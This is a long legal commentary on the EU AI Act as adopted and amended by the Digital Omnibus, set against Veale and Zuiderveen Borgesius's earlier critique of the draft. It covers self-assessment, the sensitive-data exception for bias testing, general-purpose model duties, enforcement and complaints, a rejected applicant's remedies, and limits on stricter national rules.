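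Product law usually allows self-assessment because manufacturers know their own products best. Recital 125 of the adopted Act adds that professional certifiers have little experience with the risks of AI systems, and limits their role "at least in an initial phase". Both reasons have some force. A provider knows its code and training data better than an outsider. But whether a hiring tool discriminates also depends on who applies and how the employer uses the scores, which the provider may not know. The provider also has a commercial interest in passing its own test.

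An outside check might not be much better. Providers choose and pay their notified body, and the authors note that little is known about what these bodies do, partly because they often outsource the work. Still, notified bodies can explain rules to companies and tell regulators what goes wrong in practice. The authors expected this exchange to weaken if the bodies had no work.

Margot Kaminski reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell in 2021 and pointed out that the choice of legal regime shapes how a technology is treated. Product safety law treats discrimination as another defect for the manufacturer to look for.

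The adopted Act added a new form of self-assessment. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, as most CV-sorting tools presumably do. The provider must document its reasons and register the system, but the Omnibus reduced the information it has to register.

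Other critics think the Act asks too much of companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. This is compatible with the authors' criticism of self-assessment, because the paperwork can be expensive even if nobody outside the company checks it.

The high-risk rules on human oversight clearly improved. The Draft Act required users only to follow the provider's instructions, so they could supervise a system as little as those instructions allowed. It mentioned the supervisors' "competence, training and authority" only in its preamble. Article 26(2) now requires deployers to appoint people who have all three, and to support them.

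### The data needed to find bias

An employer can check whether its software rejects too many applicants from an ethnic minority only if it knows the applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive data under the GDPR. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) examine this problem in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*. Zuiderveen Borgesius was then supervising Marvin van Bekkum's doctorate.

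Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that testers need sensitive data because other characteristics can correlate with ethnicity in ways that aren't obvious. Their later presentation, *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (2025), uses the example of the Dutch education agency, whose system relied on age, type of education and distance. These characteristics don't refer to ethnicity, but together they may reveal it. To find out, a tester can try to predict people's ethnicity from the three characteristics, which requires knowing the actual ethnicity of at least some of those people.

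Consent is of little use here because it must be freely given, and job applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. The other main route is an exception in EU or national law. In 2021, EU law had no specific exception for detecting bias, so the Draft Act introduced one in Article 10(5).

There are also serious arguments against such an exception. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published in 2024 by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that merely storing data on ethnicity can threaten people's privacy or expose them to stigma. The data may leak, and organisations may abuse the exception. The techniques for removing bias are immature, so a company might collect the data and still fail to fix its system.

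The adopted Article 10(5) included safeguards against these risks. Providers could use sensitive data only if doing so was strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They had to secure the data, restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once they had corrected the bias. They also had to record why they needed the data.

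Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the exception for covering only providers of high-risk systems. A company with a lower-risk system could not use it, even though the Draft Act encouraged such companies to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily. An employer that only used a high-risk system could not rely on it either. The adopted version kept this restriction. Van Bekkum (2024) studied that version's scope in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*.

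The Omnibus replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which extends the exception for using sensitive data to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, with the same safeguards. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that the use of such data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text requires strict necessity throughout. Providers of high-risk systems can already use the exception to prepare for the postponed rules.

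Article 4a still leaves some gaps. It permits other companies to look for bias but does not require them to, and it forbids them to share the sensitive data. An employer therefore cannot use the exception to give its applicants' ethnicity to the software company, even though that company may be the only one able to correct the system. Journalists and academics, who uncovered many of the known cases of discrimination, get no new right to use such data unless they are providers or deployers themselves.

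Kgomosotho (2025), in *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, argues that the Act's technical approach limits it to supporting non-discrimination law, and that the Act pays too little attention to proxies. He cites a Dutch case from February 2025 about job advertisements on Facebook. Facebook's algorithm showed advertisements for secretaries to an audience that was 85–97% female, and advertisements for mechanics to an audience that was 96% male. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found this discriminatory under equal treatment law, without relying on the AI Act.

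The criticism of how the Act handles proxies seems slightly too harsh, since the sensitive-data exception exists so that companies can test for proxies. But Kgomosotho is right about the Act's supporting role. Even if a lender's data is accurate, complete and representative, its model can still refuse a far larger share of ethnic minority applicants because the city is segregated. Article 10 may help the lender notice this, but non-discrimination law determines whether the refusals are justified.

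### GPT-3 and the line between provider and user

The Draft Act's transparency duties depended on a clear division between providers and users. Providers had to design chatbots so that people knew they were dealing with a machine. Users had to disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic but artificial images, audio or video of people, places or events. The authors doubted that this division would work and used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, to illustrate the problem.

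Suppose someone uses GPT-3 to write posts for Twitter. OpenAI supplies a general model, and the customer decides how to use it. If OpenAI is the provider, it is unclear whether the model must end every text with "#bot", even when the customer wants a draft law or a news article. Training the model to reveal itself in a suitable way seemed technically very difficult. If the customer is the provider, someone who has typed a few instructions takes on the duties of a software company. The problem is worse for high-risk uses, because the customer could become responsible for a conformity assessment without the expertise to carry it out. The authors suggested replacing the strict distinction between provider and customer with one that allows hybrid roles.

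The legislators kept the distinction but added a third role, the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 53, such a provider must document its model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate and reduce risks.

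The Act also came surprisingly close to the "#bot" idea. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The mark can be invisible to readers, so it need not spoil a draft law. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text on matters of public interest must disclose that use, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Marking also helps with another problem the authors had noticed, that users cannot disclose a deepfake if they do not know it is one.

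For high-risk uses, the customer can still become the provider. If an employer adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes the employer responsible for the high-risk requirements. The original provider must help, which under the Omnibus includes providing technical documentation, information about known weaknesses, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore put this prohibition in its terms, and an employer that ignores it will have to manage the conformity assessment with much less help.

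## Enforcement, complaints and the limits on national law

Most providers of high-risk systems will check their own systems, so public control depends largely on enforcement after a system goes on sale. The Draft Act left this enforcement mainly to market surveillance authorities, which are usually government departments or regulatory agencies. They can demand information, impose fines, withdraw products and order online intermediaries to stop offering them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accepted that these powers were wide, but expected weak enforcement.

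### Why the authors expected weak enforcement

Only the Draft Act's high-risk rules resembled ordinary product law. Its bans and transparency rules also applied to users, so product authorities would have to look for undisclosed deepfakes on social networks, judge whether online practices were manipulative and examine how welfare agencies scored people. It was unclear whether they could make a platform reveal who had posted a deepfake, and they probably lacked the forensic expertise to investigate one.

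These authorities also did not have to be independent of the government, unlike data protection authorities. This matters most when the system under investigation belongs to a ministry. The Commission estimated that enforcing the whole law would take between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff per member state. The authors called this "dangerously optimistic" and noted that the larger data protection authorities have hundreds of employees.

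Under the Draft Act, the authorities would get most of their information from companies. Users had to report new risks to the provider, which had to report them to the authority. The Draft Act gave people affected by a system no formal right to complain and no right to sue, and consumer groups could not complain for them. A rejected job applicant could not challenge an authority's failure to investigate, although a company could challenge a fine in court.

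Under the GDPR, by contrast, people can complain to a data protection authority and go to court if it does nothing. Such complaints have led to important judgments. The Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems complained to the Irish authority about Facebook sending data to the United States. The authority refused to investigate, but the dispute reached the Court of Justice, which in 2015 struck down the Commission decision that had allowed such transfers. The authors still saw "inaction and paralysis" in data protection, so they expected even less from the AI Act. Their comparison suggests that a right to complain is not enough if the authority lacks staff or determination.

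They did praise the proposed public database of high-risk systems. It would help authorities find illegal systems, and journalists and campaigners could search it too. Providers would have to upload their instructions for use, except in areas such as policing and migration. Even a company that built a hiring system only for its own use would have to register it, though the authors expected some firms to object that this would reveal trade secrets. But without a right to complain, people who found an illegal system there would have had few ways to force an authority to act.

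### What the adopted Act changed

Article 70 of the adopted Act requires authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias". It also requires adequate resources and permanent staff who understand fundamental rights as well as technology, but sets no minimum number. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*, an undated guide by a non-profit that works on AI risks, member states can still appoint any kind of public entity. The Act requires the stronger independence of a data protection authority only in areas such as policing, migration and the courts. An authority with closer ties to the government can therefore supervise a ministry's welfare scoring.

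The maximum fines rose for banned practices but fell for everything else. For most companies, the limit is the higher of the two amounts:

| Infringement | Draft Act | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 6% of worldwide turnover or €30 million | 7% or €35 million |
| Poor data in high-risk systems | 6% or €30 million | 3% or €15 million |
| Most other duties | 4% or €20 million | 3% or €15 million |
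| Misleading information to authorities | 2% or €10 million | 1% or €7.5 million |

The reduction in fines for poor data affects the rules most closely connected with discrimination. Each member state still decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

Article 85 responds most directly to the authors' criticism by allowing anyone who suspects an infringement to complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't require it to investigate or to reply within a fixed period. The Act also gives the complainant no right to go to court if the authority does nothing, although national administrative law may. Consumer organisations have had a stronger option since 27 July 2026, when they became able to bring collective actions over infringements of the Act. These actions protect only consumers, so they don't cover job applicants.

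Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if an organisation makes a decision that seriously affects them and bases it on a high-risk system in a listed use. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also covers decisions in which a human was seriously involved. But it does not entitle anyone to a new decision, or to information about how the system treated other people.

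Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe who could be harmed, how humans will supervise the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. The provision that sets the 3% maximum fine does not mention Articles 27 or 86, so penalties for ignoring them depend mainly on national law.

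Article 77 lets equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation that the Act requires companies to keep. If this is not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. Mittelstadt (2024) explains how to use these powers in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Mittelstadt considers the powers especially important because self-assessment is a weaker check than outside assessment.

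Existing ways of getting information often fail. In *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, Xenidis (2025) describes how French campaigners asked the family benefits agency for details of the system that scored claimants for risk. The agency released the code of older models but not the current one, and blacked out parts of the list of variables.

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council changed Article 77 so that equality bodies now request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. Equality bodies no longer have to approach the company themselves, though they keep any powers to do so under other laws. But they now depend on an authority that must act "without undue delay", with no fixed deadline, and that may not exist yet in some countries.

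### How ready the authorities are

Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025), a study of their plans. Those that had published plans often divided market surveillance among several bodies, so people may not know where to complain. By March 2026, the Commission's list contained national contact points for only 8 of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament research service briefing.

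On 6 August 2026, four days after enforcement of the transparency rules began, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no way for people to complain (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026). The authors had worried about understaffed authorities, but some countries were slow to appoint an authority at all.

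The Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

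The Omnibus also put the Commission in charge of some AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the Commission has opened an online complaint form for cases within its remit. If a national authority asks the Commission to act against one of these systems, the Commission must say within four months whether it will. The Act sets no such deadline for responding to complaints from individuals.

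### One rejected applicant

Suppose a woman with an immigrant background applies for a job at a private company in December 2026. Software ranks her CV near the bottom, and a recruiter rejects her a few minutes later. She suspects that the software disadvantages people of her ethnicity.

Non-discrimination law offers a rejected job applicant the most, because it can lead to compensation. She can go to the equality body or sue the employer, but she must first show facts that suggest discrimination, and she has seen only her own rejection. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to find out whether the employer hired someone else, but that a national court may count a complete refusal to provide information against the employer.

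She can also use the GDPR to ask the employer for her data and, if the decision was automated, for an explanation. The decision may count as automated even though a recruiter was involved. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it added that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a company cannot simply refuse by citing trade secrets. If the employer ignores her, she can complain to the data protection authority, and go to court if she hears nothing from the authority within three months. But these rights concern her own case, so she still will not learn how many other applicants from her ethnic group the software ranked low.

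The AI Act adds little for now. She can complain under Article 85 if her country has an authority to receive the complaint, but the requirements for recruitment software do not apply until December 2027. She would have a better case if the employer had used software to read her emotions in a video interview, because that is already banned. The employer can also argue that it does not yet owe her an explanation under Article 86. That article has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply yet.

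From December 2027 her position should improve. The employer will have to tell her that it uses a high-risk system, and she will be able to ask what role the system played. The equality body can request the provider's documentation, including any tests for bias. If these show that the software wrongly rejects qualified applicants from her ethnic group more often than those from other groups, she may have enough evidence to shift the burden of proof to the employer. These changes may not help her if the employer uses an older, unchanged tool that is exempt from the new rules.

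This fits the argument of Lamprinoudis (2025), in *It Takes (At Least) Two to Tango*, that the Act can support non-discrimination law by banning some systems that are prone to discriminate, setting requirements that reduce the risk in others, and helping affected people seek legal protection. The requirements matter most to the applicant because they create evidence she could not collect herself. But that evidence does not decide the case, and Mittelstadt warns that statistics can be difficult to use in court.

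### Can a country adopt stricter rules?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the Draft Act might prevent countries that find these protections too weak from adding their own, even for systems on which it imposed no requirements. The Draft Act was based on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that trade can flow freely. Under maximum harmonisation, member states may not set stricter rules in the field that an EU law covers. They must accept products that comply with the EU law and stop applying national rules that conflict with it.

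The Draft Act defined AI to include "logic" and "statistical" approaches, which are found in most software, and purported to harmonise the sale and use of all such systems. But its detailed duties applied mainly to the much smaller group of high-risk systems. EU product laws do not usually harmonise areas in which they set no requirements.

The authors thought the effect was clearest for sales. A country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems sold there would have to rely on narrow exceptions in the treaty and get the Commission's approval. The effect on national rules about use was less certain, because earlier EU laws of this type had not regulated users after a product was installed.

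The 2016 tobacco case *Philip Morris* suggested a possible way around the limits on national law. An EU directive regulated cigarette packets but let member states go further, for example by requiring plain packaging. Tobacco companies argued that this made the directive unlawful, because a law based on Article 114 cannot harmonise a field and also leave countries free to add stricter rules. The Court of Justice rejected this argument, holding that the directive harmonised only certain aspects of packaging, so countries could still regulate the rest.

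The Court relied on the directive's wording, which referred to "certain aspects" and expressly allowed stricter national rules in some areas. The Draft Act had no comparable wording for its whole scope. The authors therefore worried that France might not be able to keep applying its rules from 2016 and 2017, which require public bodies to explain how an algorithm contributed to a decision about someone. These rules are not limited to high-risk systems.

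Even if the Draft Act harmonised only some aspects of AI, companies could challenge national restrictions on the others under the EU's free movement rules. The Court of Justice can treat a limit on using a product as a trade barrier, because people are less likely to buy something they can hardly use. The country must then show that the limit is justified and proportionate.

There is a good case for uniform rules. A small company that sells hiring software across the EU could hardly run a different bias test for each of 27 countries, and common rules also protect people whose own governments would do little. The authors accepted this argument for high-risk systems, where the requirements are complex. They objected to the "cliff edge" between these and other systems, for which the EU would impose almost no rules and also stop member states from making their own. They thought the Draft Act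 might deregulate more than it regulated.

The adopted Act settles some of these questions. The table includes software that landlords use to select tenants, which the Act does not list as a high-risk use.

| National rule | Position under the adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Better protection for workers when employers use AI | Allowed by Article 2(11), including through collective agreements |
| Stricter limits on facial recognition in public places | Allowed by Article 5(5) |
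| A duty on public bodies to explain decisions made with AI | Allowed by Article 50(6), which preserves national transparency duties for deployers |
| A compulsory bias test before anyone may sell tenant-selection software | Probably barred, unless a treaty exception applies |
| A ban on landlords using such software | Disputed |

The French rules therefore seem safe. But Article 2(11) protects "workers", and a job applicant may not count as one, so a national law on recruitment software might fall outside it.

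Both sides of the remaining dispute can find support in the text. Recital 1 still rules out national restrictions on the use of AI "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation", and Article 1, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, still refers to harmonised rules for AI systems in general. On this reading, the exceptions for workers and facial recognition imply that countries need permission for any other restriction. But in *Philip Morris*, the Court treated similar exceptions as a sign that the EU had harmonised only part of the field, which supports the opposite reading.

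The limits on national law also depend on how the Act defines AI. The adopted definition covers only systems that "infer" how to produce their output, so countries remain free to regulate simpler programs. This creates a dilemma for equality bodies, because the broad reading that Shrishak and Pénicaud recommend could also prevent more national laws. The general non-discrimination clause that Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius propose would probably carry less of this risk, because it applies to unfair treatment with or without AI.
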